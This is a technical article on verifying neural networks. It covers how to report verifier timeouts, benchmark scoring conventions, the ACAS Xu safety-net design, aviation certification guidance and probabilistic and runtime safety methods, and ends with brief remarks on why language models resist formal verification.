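The upper end assumes that the network classifies every timed-out image correctly. This is reasonable, because a misclassified image is itself a counterexample that the tool would find at once.

The table does not show which network is more robust in any of the three pairs, because the ranges overlap in each. At ε = 2/255, CNN-7's certified accuracy is 5.76 percentage points higher than Wide CNN-7's, but Wide CNN-7 could be anything from 12.34 points less robust to 8.57 points more robust.

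The lower figure, 66.04% for CNN-7, is still the right one for someone who wants to count only pictures proven robust. But part of the difference between two networks' certified accuracies may come from one network being harder to verify, so it is a mistake to treat the whole difference as a difference in robustness.

A report could state the first result like this: "α,β-CROWN, with its standard settings and 1,000 seconds per picture, proved 6,604 of 10,000 test pictures robust at ε = 2/255 and timed out on 658. Robust accuracy on this test set is between 66.04% and 72.62%." The statement would still need to name the machine and the tool's version, which Ladner and colleagues do not give for these runs. A faster machine would probably have produced fewer timeouts with the same limit.

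Longer time limits can narrow the range, but computing time rises quickly. The 2,994 timeouts in the table took up about 35 days of computing without deciding any picture. In their study of certified training, Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should train networks that need little computation to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to gain a few more proofs.

The range describes only the pictures in the test set. An estimate for new pictures of the same kind also has to allow for sampling error. For 10,000 pictures, the usual 95% margin is about 0.9 points on either side, which widens the range for Wide CNN-7 to roughly 59.3–75.5%. For 100 pictures, the margin is about 9 points. Using more pictures reduces the sampling error but leaves the share of timeouts about the same.

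### How attacks lower the upper end

New proofs raise the lower end of the range, and new counterexamples reduce the upper end. Finding a counterexample usually takes less computing than completing a proof, so a sensible next step is to run a stronger attack on only the pictures that timed out. If such an attack found 400 counterexamples among Wide CNN-7's 1,433 timeouts, the range would shrink from 60.28–74.61% to 60.28–70.61%.

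This calculation also shows how many timeouts would have to be resolved to rank the two networks with certainty. The attack would have to find counterexamples for 858 of Wide CNN-7's timeouts (60%) to bring its upper end below the 66.04% already proven for CNN-7. For Wide CNN-7 to rank first with certainty, a verifier would have to prove 1,235 of its timeouts, though fewer would be enough if CNN-7's upper end also fell.

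An attack that finds nothing leaves the range unchanged, however long it ran. Some evidence suggests that another standard attack would not find much in these runs. Ladner and colleagues took 60 instances from them for their benchmark, and 18 of the 60 had timed out. SuperSimple's ordinary gradient attack found 11 counterexamples among the 60, and no tool found more. A user would therefore need a different kind of attack or a far more thorough one to have a good chance of lowering the upper end substantially.

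Many papers report accuracy under attack, the share of images that the network classifies correctly both before and after a particular attack. This is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower bound, so a paper that reports both gives a range. The verifier may also have found counterexamples that the attack missed, which would lower the upper bound.

### Why leaving out the timeouts misleads

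Percentages calculated only from the decided pictures can mislead because they leave out the timeouts. The table below gives the outcomes for the two networks at ε = 2/255. The number of refuted pictures follows by subtraction, assuming that every run without a proof or a counterexample timed out.

| Outcome | CNN-7 | Wide CNN-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 1,646 | 1,463 |
| Classified correctly, then refuted | 1,092 | 1,076 |
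| Proven robust | 6,604 | 6,028 |
| Timeout | 658 | 1,433 |

Excluding timeouts, the proven share is 6,604 of 9,342 images (70.7%) for CNN-7 and 6,028 of 8,567 (70.4%) for Wide CNN-7. These percentages are almost equal, and they don't show that one network has more than twice as many undecided images as the other.

The timed-out pictures can't be like the decided ones, as these percentages require, because the decided pictures include all the misclassified ones, which never time out. A more careful version of the shortcut compares the timeouts only with correctly classified pictures. Of those that α,β-CROWN decided, 85.8% were robust for CNN-7 and 84.9% for Wide CNN-7. If the same shares held for the timeouts, robust accuracy would be 71.7% for CNN-7 and 72.4% for Wide CNN-7, which reverses the order.

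The second assumption has no firm basis either. A picture times out because the bounds were too loose to prove it robust and the attack failed to find a counterexample. Such pictures may be robust more often or less often than the decided ones, and we cannot tell which from the decided pictures alone.

Dropping timeouts also rewards weak tools. Suppose a verifier without an attack proves 5,000 pictures robust and times out on the other 5,000. Every picture it decided is robust, so dropping the timeouts gives a robust accuracy of 100%.

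The choice of total can also confuse readers. CNN-7's 6,604 proofs cover 66.04% of all test pictures but 79.1% of those it classifies correctly. Both percentages are legitimate, but researchers should state which total they used, particularly if they removed the misclassified pictures before verification.

### Comparing tools by count and by time

The simplest way to compare verifiers is to count how many instances each one decides. This count ignores speed, while an average time needs a rule for unfinished runs. Suppose two tools each run on ten instances with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. Tool A decides eight in 10 seconds each, and tool B decides nine in 60 seconds each.

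A common rule is the penalised average runtime, or PAR. PAR-2 counts each undecided instance as twice the time limit. More generally, for N instances, a limit of T seconds and a penalty factor k,

PAR-k = (total time on decided instances + k × T × number of undecided instances) / N

For tool A, PAR-2 is (80 + 2 × 200) / 10 = 48 seconds. For tool B, it is (540 + 200) / 10 = 74 seconds. A lower value is better.

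| Measure | Tool A | Tool B | Better tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances decided | 8 | 9 | B |
| Average time on decided instances | 10 s | 60 s | A |
| PAR-1 | 28 s | 64 s | A |
| PAR-2 | 48 s | 74 s | A |
| PAR-10 | 208 s | 154 s | B |

The order changes at a penalty factor of 4.6. The results don't establish 2 as the correct factor, so researchers should check whether their ranking holds under a different one. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) does this for three methods on 240 instances with a limit of 300 seconds. The methods solved 89, 175 and 213 instances, and their order was the same under PAR-1, PAR-2 and PAR-10.

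According to *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025), satisfiability solver competitions commonly use both the number of solved instances and PAR-2. *The QBF Gallery 2023* (2026), an evaluation of solvers for a richer kind of logical formula, also uses PAR-2 to separate solvers. Its time limit is 900 seconds, so each unsolved formula counts as 1,800 seconds.

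PAR-2 counts every failure as twice the time limit, whatever the cause. *AutoSAT* (2024) gives an example with a 100-second limit, where one run takes 80 seconds, one exceeds the limit and one returns no result. The last two each count as 200 seconds, so the average is 160. A tool that crashes within a second on an unsupported network gets the same value as one that searches until the limit, which is another reason to publish the count for each outcome.

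Averages over decided instances alone have the opposite weakness, because they omit the failures. *parSAT* (2025) compares solvers for formulas about floating-point numbers, using each solver's average time on the formulas it found solutions for. parSAT averaged 0.1 seconds, and the next fastest solver averaged 25.86 seconds. But parSAT found about 6% fewer solutions than the best solver, and its average excludes the formulas it missed.

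König's results for VeriNet show how much such conventions can change an average. VeriNet decided 1,799 of 2,500 MNIST instances, with a limit of 3,600 seconds per instance. König reports an average of 263 seconds, which counts each timeout as 3,600 seconds and includes only instances that at least one of the five CPU tools decided. The other averages below are calculated from the same results.

| Instances included | Time counted for each failure | VeriNet's average |
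|---|---|---|
| The 1,799 that VeriNet decided | – | about 52 s |
| The 1,913 that at least one CPU tool decided | 3,600 s | 263 s |
| All 2,500 | 3,600 s | about 1,050 s |
| All 2,500 | 7,200 s (PAR-2) | about 2,060 s |

The choice of measure can also influence how tools are designed. In the *International Competition on Graph Counting Algorithms 2023* (2023), the solver Drifters spent 100 seconds on preparation for every problem and ranked lower by PAR-2 than by the number of problems solved. The official ranking counted only solved problems, so solving them faster did not improve a solver's rank. Under a PAR-2 ranking, Drifters would not have spent a fixed time on preparation.

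### Cactus plots and what they leave out

A cactus plot doesn't require choosing a penalty. It shows how many instances each tool had decided after any given time. In the example above, tool A's curve jumps to eight at 10 seconds and then stays flat. Tool B's curve stays at zero until 60 seconds and then jumps to nine. The plot therefore shows that tool A decides more instances for any limit between 10 and 60 seconds, and tool B for any limit from 60 to 100.

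Curves from real verifiers also cross. König found that MN-BaB, a GPU verifier, decided more MNIST instances than α,β-CROWN at short running times, but α,β-CROWN decided more by the end. Many easy instances finish within a second or two, so a logarithmic time axis usually makes the early part of the plot easier to read.

A cactus plot shows timeouts only as the gap between the end of a curve and the total number of instances, so it should mark that total. A flat curve near the time limit suggests that a little more time would not help much, but it does not show what would happen with ten times as much. The plot also does not show which instances each tool decided, so two curves that both end at 800 may represent the same instances or very different sets.

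Someone who intends to run several tools needs to know how much they overlap. A tool's marginal contribution is the number of instances that a group of tools would lose without it. König also calculates the Shapley value, which averages a tool's contribution over every order in which one could add the tools to the group. The three GPU verifiers had these results on the MNIST networks with ReLUs:

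| Tool | Decided | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 0 | 966 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 18 | 903 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 8 | 440 |

α,β-CROWN decided the most instances but contributed none of its own, because at least one of the other two had also decided each of them. Its Shapley value is nevertheless the highest, since it contributes a great deal whenever it joins the group early. A user who can run only one of these tools should look at the first column, and a user who already runs two should look at the marginal contribution of the third.

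### Points for answers and penalties for errors

Competition organisers also have to decide how to score wrong answers relative to missing ones. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer, deducts 150 for an incorrect one and gives zero for a timeout, an error or an "unknown". In 2025 the organisers dropped an earlier bonus for speed, according to that year's competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, so a correct answer earns the same score at any point within the time limit.

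The penalty determines when a guess pays. If a tool cannot decide an instance but prints "holds", and this is right with probability p, it can expect

10p − 150(1 − p) = 160p − 150

points. This is positive only if p is greater than 150/160, or 93.75%. A less certain tool does better to print "unknown". SV-COMP sets almost the same threshold, although it gives twice as many points for a proof as for a violation.

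| Answer | VNN-COMP 2026 | SV-COMP 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "holds" | +10 | +2 |
| Correct "violated" | +10 | +1 |
| Wrong "holds" | −150 | −32 |
| Wrong "violated" | −150 | −16 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| A guess pays above | 93.75% | 94.1% |

The two competitions differ more in how they establish that an answer is right. Every SV-COMP task comes with an expected result. In many categories a tool must also supply a witness, a file with evidence for its answer, and even a correct answer scores no points unless a separate program confirms that evidence.

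In VNN-COMP, by contrast, a tool loses points for a wrong "holds" only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. So p in the formula is the probability that no other tool refutes the answer, which can be much higher than the probability that the property is true. On the vision-transformer benchmark, where no tool found a counterexample, a program that printed "holds" for all 200 instances without reading them would have received full marks.

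The scores for whole benchmarks weaken the penalty further, because the organisers list a score of 0 for any tool whose points on a benchmark fall below zero. A tool with zero or negative points on a benchmark therefore loses nothing by guessing wrong, so the 93.75% threshold applies only while a tool's total is positive.

The penalty can change the ranking of tools that have points to lose. NeuralSAT decided 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP instances, more than all but three other tools, but 86 penalties took its total to −3,270 points and its score to 0. Without the penalties, it would have scored 89.2 on that benchmark and narrowly overtaken PyRAT for third place overall. On ACAS Xu, one penalty moved nnenum from a tie for fifth place to eighth.

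VNN-COMP also divides each tool's points on a benchmark by those of the best tool and multiplies by 100, so the best tool scores 100 even if it leaves instances undecided. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on the traffic-sign benchmark after deciding 36 of 45 instances. On the vision transformer benchmark it scored 61.5 for 123 proofs, because ACT reported 200. If the organisers withdrew ACT's unconfirmed proofs, α,β-CROWN would score 100 for the same 123 proofs.

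Readers who want to know what a tool can do should therefore start with the numbers of proofs, counterexamples and penalties, which Ladner and colleagues list separately for each benchmark. SV-COMP goes further and publishes one ranking that counts only proofs and another that counts only violations.

### How the choice of instances changes the result

The share of instances that a verifier decides applies only to the set they came from, and benchmark designers rarely choose that set to represent ordinary use. For the vision-transformer benchmark, they started with the CIFAR-10 test images. They removed images for which an attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample and images that simple linear bounds could prove robust. They then randomly chose 100 of the remaining images for each of the two networks.

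α,β-CROWN proved 123 of these 200 instances, or 61.5%. This cannot be the networks' robust accuracy, since they classify only 59.78% and 62.21% of unmodified pictures correctly. A made-up example shows how little such a percentage reveals. Two networks each classify 6,000 of 10,000 pictures correctly, and a verifier proves 60% of the pictures that remain after the same two filters.

| Pictures | Network A | Network B |
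|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Removed because an attack refutes them | 2,000 | 500 |
| Removed because simple bounds prove them | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Left for the benchmark | 1,000 | 500 |
| Proven by the verifier | 600 | 300 |
| Certified accuracy | 36% | 53% |

The benchmark result is 60% for both networks, but their certified accuracies differ by 17 percentage points. A reader could calculate certified accuracy from the benchmark result if they knew how many pictures each filter removed, but Ladner and colleagues do not give these numbers for the vision transformers.

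Other benchmarks filter differently. The CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out the easy proofs but includes some pictures with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to catch unsound tools. For a benchmark on electrical power grids, the designers adjusted the size of the permitted changes and the limits in the properties according to whether an attack easily found a counterexample. The share of violated properties in these benchmarks therefore partly reflects the designers' choices.

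In Challenging Certified Training, the designer selected instances by running time. For each of the six networks, the benchmark contains two instances that α,β-CROWN had decided within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that had timed out. Instances that had timed out make up 30% of the benchmark but only 5% of the original runs. The best tool decided 63% of the benchmark. α,β-CROWN had decided 95% of the full set, though with a longer time limit.

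When the size of each group is known, weighting can correct for this kind of selection. Suppose a new tool decides all 42 of the instances that α,β-CROWN had finished and half of the 18 former timeouts. Its unweighted share is 51 of 60, or 85%. Weighting each group's result by its true share of the full set gives an estimate of 95% × 1 + 5% × 0.5, or about 97.5%. The result for the former timeouts is uncertain because the sample has only 18 of them, but it has little effect on the total because they make up only 5% of the full set.

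Choosing instances by one tool's running time also biases comparisons between tools. If a researcher collects instances on which tool A timed out and then runs tool B on them, tool B cannot do worse than tool A, because the set leaves out every instance that tool A decided and tool B could not. A fair comparison requires running both tools on instances chosen without regard to either tool's results.

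Developers also have some influence over the benchmarks they compete on. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 main track, and a benchmark enters that track only if at least half of the participants vote for it. Developers can also tune their tools to the benchmarks beforehand, so König used default settings.

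## Deciding on safety when part of the evidence is inconclusive

Suppose a verifier proves a property on 95% of the input set and times out on the rest. An engineer or regulator then has to decide whether to use the network on the remaining 5%. They can treat that part as unsafe, treat it as untested, or accept it based on other evidence. The choice depends mainly on how much harm a failure would do and on what else could handle those inputs.

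### Three readings of an inconclusive result

| Reading | What the user does | Argument for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Keeps the network away from the undecided inputs | Nobody has shown that the rule holds there, and a wrong guess may cost lives | It may replace a safe network with something worse |
| Untested | Disregards the run and looks for evidence elsewhere | A timeout depends on the tool, the machine and the limit | It leaves the decision open |
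| Acceptable with other evidence | Uses the network and documents the reasons | Engineers rarely have a complete proof for any complex system | The other evidence may not cover the undecided inputs |

Treating undecided inputs as unsafe only works if a safe fallback can take over. For example, a collision-avoidance system that switched off for every input without a proof would leave the aircraft unprotected in the encounters that are hardest to analyse.

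On its own, a timeout is most accurately described as "untested". The two timeouts in the first section's MathWorks example came from a limit on the search and gave little information about the networks. But a project can't keep treating the undecided inputs as merely untested once the network is in use, because deploying it means accepting them.

Anyone who accepts inconclusive results should check that the other evidence covers the same inputs. Ten thousand test flights without a failure help little if none of them entered the input region where the verifier timed out.

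A simple calculation shows how strong the other evidence has to be. Let p be the probability that the network fails when an undecided input arises, H the harm from a failure, and F the cost of using a fallback on that occasion. On average, using the network is the better choice only if

p × H < F

If a failure is 10,000 times as bad as using the fallback, the network is worth using only if its probability of failure, p, is below 0.01%. Evidence that only shows p is at most 1% is far too weak. A timeout alone provides no estimate of p.

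### What a failed search for a counterexample is worth

In many runs that time out, the verifier has already attacked the network without finding a counterexample. This is evidence of safety if the attack would probably have found a counterexample had one existed. It is not proof, since the attack may have missed one.

Let q be the probability, before the search, that the property is false, and let d be the probability that the search finds a counterexample when one exists. After a failed search, the probability that the property is false is

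q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

If q is 20%, the result depends on d as follows:

| Probability of finding an existing counterexample (d) | Probability that the property is still false |
|---|---|
| 0% (no search) | 20% |
| 21% | 16.5% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 85% | 3.6% |
| 99% | 0.25% |

Two of these values of d come from results in earlier sections. The strong attacks on SoundnessBench found 21% of the planted counterexamples. This rate is too pessimistic for ordinary networks, where nobody has hidden counterexamples on purpose. In the VNN-COMP 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues, SuperSimple's simple attack found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN. This figure is probably too optimistic, because it leaves out violations that both tools missed. Users can estimate d for their own networks by running the attack on similar properties that a complete verifier has already refuted.

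Random tests support a different claim, a bound on how often the network fails. If it fails on a share p of the inputs it meets, n independent tests drawn from the same distribution all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If a million such tests all pass, we can therefore be 95% confident that the network fails on fewer than about three inputs in a million.

Tests that find no violation do not show that no violating input exists. In a network with five inputs, a region that spans a hundredth of each input's range takes up one ten-billionth of the input space, so a million random tests have only a 0.01% chance of hitting it. Cofer (2023) describes a collision-avoidance network that did not turn the aircraft away from an incoming intruder when the two were at the minimum distance.

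For the most serious failures, testing alone would take too long. Aviation's usual target is about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

Simulations can also produce false alarms. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how CORA checks networks that control moving systems. CORA first simulates random runs. If one of them breaks the rule, CORA repeats that run with guaranteed bounds before reporting a violation, because simulations are not sound. If no run breaks the rule, CORA attempts a proof.

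Testing amounts to a proof only if the system accepts a finite list of inputs and the tests cover all of them. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) bases a collision-avoidance design on this principle.

### The hybrid ACAS Xu design

The standard version of ACAS Xu uses lookup tables, not neural networks. For each encounter, the tables contain a cost for every advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest cost. The tables take up about 4 GB, while the latest version of one common flight computer has 512 MB of memory, according to Christensen and colleagues.

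Networks are far smaller than the lookup tables, but they do not reproduce them reliably. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables on 92% to 99% of the states where the advisory is "clear of conflict", but on only 57% to 70% of the states that require a turn. An overall average can hide this difference. If nine in ten states were clear of conflict, the network that scored 97.8% and 57.4% would still agree with the tables on about 94% of all states.

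Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, combine both methods. Their hybrid uses networks where a verifier has proven that they match the tables, and an extract from the tables everywhere else. They call this extract the safety net. The design works as follows:

1. Divide the input space into boxes whose edges are grid values from the tables.
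2. For each box b, list the advisories that the tables allow there.
3. Try to prove that the network returns only those advisories for every input in the box, that is, NN(b) ⊆ Table(b).
4. Store every box without a proof in the safety net, with its table entries.
5. In flight, use the stored entries if the aircraft's state lies in one of these boxes, and the network otherwise.

In this design, a box on which the verifier times out goes into the safety net, just like a box with a counterexample, and the aircraft follows the original tables there. A weaker verifier leaves more boxes inconclusive, so the system needs more memory, but it is no less safe as long as the verifier is sound.

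Damour and colleagues first ran DeepPoly, which computes linear bounds and can return only "holds" or "unknown". They then ran two complete verifiers, Reluplex and Planet, on the boxes that DeepPoly left undecided. To keep the task manageable, they fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second and considered only encounters without vertical separation. This left three inputs (the distance and two angles) and 304,000 boxes. For each of three sets of networks, DeepPoly took 14 to 16 minutes and the complete verifiers another 48 to 63 hours. The boxes that needed the complete verifiers were in the regions where ACAS Xu orders a turn, which are the most important for safety.

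Each stored box takes 24 bytes, for two corners with three coordinates each. The storage figures therefore show roughly how many boxes had no proof:

| Networks and source of the figure | Storage for unproven boxes | Unproven boxes | Proven share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ACAS Xu networks, Damour | 974 kB | about 40,600 | 86.6% |
| New networks with layers of equal width, Damour | 4.1 kB | about 170 | 99.9% |
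| The same, Christensen | 162 kB | about 6,750 | 97.8% |
| New networks with narrowing layers, Damour | 4.0 kB | about 170 | 99.9% |
| The same, Christensen | 39 kB | about 1,600 | 99.5% |

The two papers give different figures for the new networks, although Christensen and colleagues cite the earlier study as the source of theirs. Both sets of figures show far fewer unproven boxes for the new networks than for the original ones. None of the figures separates boxes with a real disagreement from boxes that the verifiers failed to decide.

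The proofs also cover only fixed speeds, a limit that the percentages do not show. Covering all speeds would take about 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. If every pair of speeds took 48 hours, a single machine would need about eight months. Damour and colleagues consider their fixed speeds the worst case most of the time, because the advisories are similar at lower speeds, but they do not prove this for every encounter.

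A proof for a box also does not guarantee that the network gives the same advisory as the tables at every point in the box. About 13% of the boxes contain more than one advisory. If the tables give "strong left" at one corner and "strong right" at another, the network passes even if it returns "strong left" just beside the second corner.

Finally, the proofs compare single decisions with the tables, and do not show that the aircraft will stay apart over a whole encounter. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analyses the original networks together with the motion of the aircraft. Its method rounds the system's state to a grid and works backwards from the unsafe states. If it cannot prove the rounded system safe, it refines the grid and tries again, until it finds either a proof or a case in which the original system fails. It found such failures, but could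 prove the rounded system safe under stricter assumptions about the aircraft's own speed. The networks it analysed had no safety net, so these failures are not evidence against the hybrid, but the hybrid needs a similar analysis.

### Designs that avoid undecided regions

Christensen and colleagues avoid undecided boxes by running each network on all of its grid points. Wherever a network is wrong, they store the correct advisory. They apply this method to two simplified, open-source relatives of the system: HCAS, which advises on turns, and VCAS, which advises on climbs and descents.

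| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points where the network is correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Both systems return the correct advisory at every grid point, but in flight most states lie between grid points, and the system rounds them to the nearest one. HCAS has 41 values for the direction to the intruder, about nine degrees apart. The test does not show whether the advisory for one of these values is also right for an intruder a few degrees away from it. With the original tables, advisories between grid points are found by interpolation. A full ACAS Xu would also need about 1.2 billion states per network, so Christensen and colleagues warn against treating the sizes of these two systems as estimates for a real one.

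*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) had already proposed placing such a rounding step in front of the ACAS Xu networks. One pass over the grid can then check many properties. At 100,000 runs a second, a pass over the roughly 90 million states in one ACAS Xu table would take 15 minutes. The method is impractical for networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers.

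A system that rounds its inputs anyway may not need a network. Boniol and colleagues compress the tables exactly with binary decision diagrams, which are decision trees that store identical branches only once. One table with about 90 million states became a diagram with 483,638 nodes. The diagrams give the same advisory as the tables in every state, but they drop the costs of the other advisories. Designers should compare a hybrid with an exact alternative like this one before they spend days on verification.

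### What aviation guidance asks for

The published guidance on machine learning from EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, is Issue 02 of its concept paper, from April 2024. It covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Christensen and colleagues describe three of its objectives that bear on verification:

- LM-04 asks for measurable limits on how much worse the model may do on new inputs than on its training data.
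- LM-10 asks the applicant to verify the trained model against its requirements.
- IMP-11 asks for the same verification of the model in the form that will run on the aircraft.

The guidance also calls for evidence that the model behaves stably across its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. An unfinished run provides no such evidence for its part of the domain, so the applicant has to get it another way. Christensen and colleagues argue that their safety nets meet all three objectives because the system has no errors at any grid point. This is their own interpretation, and an authority may still ask about the states between grid points.

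EASA's guidance is still changing. Its Proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems. According to Christensen and colleagues, it splits LM-04 into a limit the applicant argues for in advance and a check of the finished model. An exhaustive test can satisfy the check even where the theoretical limits are too loose for the first part. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) still listed Issue 03 as proposed.

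Binding rules are at an earlier stage. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, was open for comment for three months. The proposal sets out a general framework. A second, planned for 2026, would apply it to individual areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

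Two other documents deal specifically with formal proofs. ISO/IEC 24029-2 is an international standard, not limited to aviation, on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023), by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, examines how proofs could support certification, using the example of a network that estimates a component's remaining useful life.

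The decision depends partly on how hard the fallback is to provide. Suppose a maintenance network estimates a component's remaining life from sensor readings. A sensible property to verify is that more wear never leads to a longer estimate. If the verifier leaves 4% of the readings undecided, the operator can treat them as unsafe and inspect the component whenever one occurs, which adds only a few inspections. A collision-avoidance system that treats undecided inputs as unsafe needs another source that can give a correct advisory within a second.

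Applicants often present their evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to the evidence for it. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* applies this method to a standard that the industry groups EUROCAE and SAE are preparing. Damour and colleagues built an assurance case with 120 elements for their hybrid, in a notation that includes "defeaters", circumstances in which a conclusion may not be true. An undecided region fits this description well. Recording it as a defeater keeps it visible until someone proves the property there, adds a fallback or gives reasons for accepting the risk.

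### Proven fractions and probabilities

Where no fallback exists, a user can try to show that the undecided inputs rarely occur. The simplest measure is the fraction of the input space for which the property has been proven. If a sound verifier divides the space into 10,000 boxes of equal size and proves 9,700 of them, the property holds for every input in 97% of the volume. This guarantee does not depend on how people use the system, but it also does not show how often inputs from the remaining 3% will occur. For example, close-range encounters take up a small part of ACAS Xu's input space, but the system is designed to handle them.

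Probabilistic verification weights each box by the probability that an input falls in it. Let B be the total probability of the boxes in which every input breaks the rule, and U the total for the undecided boxes. Then

B ≤ probability of a violation ≤ B + U

If B is 1% and U is 2%, the probability of a violation is between 1% and 3%. Stopping the search early still gives a valid range, so a timeout is less of a problem here than in ordinary verification.

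Boetius and colleagues distinguish sound methods, which give a range certain to contain the true probability, from "probably sound" methods, whose answer is correct only with a chosen probability. Probably sound methods are often faster because they use samples. Boetius and colleagues' own method is sound, and it took 21 seconds on average on an ACAS Xu case study, while an earlier tool took 33 minutes.

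*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) tests three methods on ACAS Xu property 2. A branch-and-bound method timed out on every benchmark. The other two, ProbStar and the paper's new method, returned ranges, and the new method always left less probability undecided. All three methods set aside regions smaller than 0.00001, so some probability can remain undecided however long they run.

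All these ranges depend on the assumed distribution of inputs. If some inputs are up to k times as likely as assumed, the upper limit can grow by a factor of k. With k = 10, an upper limit of 3% can become 30%. The ranges do not hold against an attacker, who can choose a violating input every time.

### Conformal prediction and randomised smoothing

For conformal prediction, which NNV offers for larger networks, the user runs the network on n calibration inputs and gives each a score, for example how far the output lies outside a predicted range. The method then sorts the scores and takes the one in position

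k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and α is the accepted error rate. The score of a new input will be no higher than this one with a probability of at least 1 − α. The reason is that a new score from the same source is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 positions in the order. With 999 calibration inputs and α = 1%, the method takes the 990th score and widens the predicted range by that amount. If the whole widened range satisfies the rule, a new input will satisfy it with a probability of at least 99%.

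The calibration inputs and the new input must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but flights in a new region or inputs from an attacker may not be. The 99% is an average over both possible calibration sets and inputs. With 999 calibration inputs, the true figure for a particular set typically differs from 99% by about 0.3 percentage points. The overall figure would also be 99% if a network satisfied the rule on all ordinary inputs but on only 90% of a rare kind that makes up a tenth of the total.

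Randomised smoothing protects against an attacker, but it does so by replacing the classifier. The new classifier g adds random noise to a picture many times, runs the original classifier f on each noisy copy and returns the most common class. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose f returns class A on noisy copies of a picture with a probability of at least p, where p is above 0.5. Then g returns class A for every picture within a straight-line distance of

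R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. In a CIFAR-10 picture, changing all 3,072 values by 2/255 moves the picture by a distance of 0.43, so the guarantee covers every change of that size. Changing them all by 8/255 moves it by 1.74, which is outside the guarantee.

The formula is exact, but nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so users estimate it from samples. The certificate therefore holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. Even if the network classifies all 100,000 noisy copies as A, they only show with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99993, which limits R to about 0.95 for σ = 0.25.

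Smoothing gives a guarantee for the smoothed classifier g, not the original network f, so a user whose verifier timed out on f can't use it to complete the proof. To rely on the guarantee, they have to deploy g, which requires many runs of the network for each picture and often classifies unmodified pictures less accurately than f.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks each input while the system operates and hands control to a fallback when the network might be wrong. The combined system obeys the rule if the property has been proven to hold throughout a region, the monitor lets the network act only inside that region, and the fallback is safe starting from any state in which it may have to take over.

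The monitor has to allow for measurement errors and delays. If a proof covers all distances above 5,000 feet and the sensor may be wrong by 50 feet, the monitor must switch at a reading of 5,050 feet. At the speeds in Damour and colleagues' study, two aircraft flying head-on approach each other at 852 feet a second. If switching takes half a second, the monitor needs another 426 feet and must start switching at 5,476 feet.

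Where no proven region exists, some monitors flag inputs that differ from the training data. Their guarantee is limited by their measured detection rate. If 1% of inputs are risky and the monitor catches 98% of them, the network still handles 0.02% of all inputs without protection. The real share may be higher, since a monitor can miss the same unusual inputs that the network mishandles. False alarms also matter, because a fallback that takes over too often may itself cause accidents.

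A fallback also has to exist. A warehouse robot can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight can't.

### Large language models

No verifier can prove general statements about how a large language model behaves. Developers instead base their safety evaluations on examples, which come from fixed sets of test prompts, attempts by people and programs to provoke harmful answers, and reports of incidents after release.

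Testing every prompt is infeasible, since even GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^47 ten-token prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to 10,000 randomly sampled prompts, its failure rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. At 100 million similar prompts a day, that still allows up to 30,000 harmful answers daily. Attackers also search for prompts that produce harmful answers, so the average rate may not apply to them.

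The main argument for investing in formal guarantees is that a proof would also cover attacks nobody has thought of yet. Supporters can point out that verification has improved quickly before. ACAS Xu properties that once took days to verify now take seconds.

Language models face different obstacles, however, and more computing power will not remove all of them. The GPT-2 certificates described in the section on memory were not strictly sound, and they covered only slight changes to the numbers that represent the input. An attacker who rewords a request changes those numbers much more. Nobody has a formula that separates harmful answers from harmless ones, so a verifier would have no exact property to check. Developers also replace their models often, and a proof about one set of weights does not carry over to the next.

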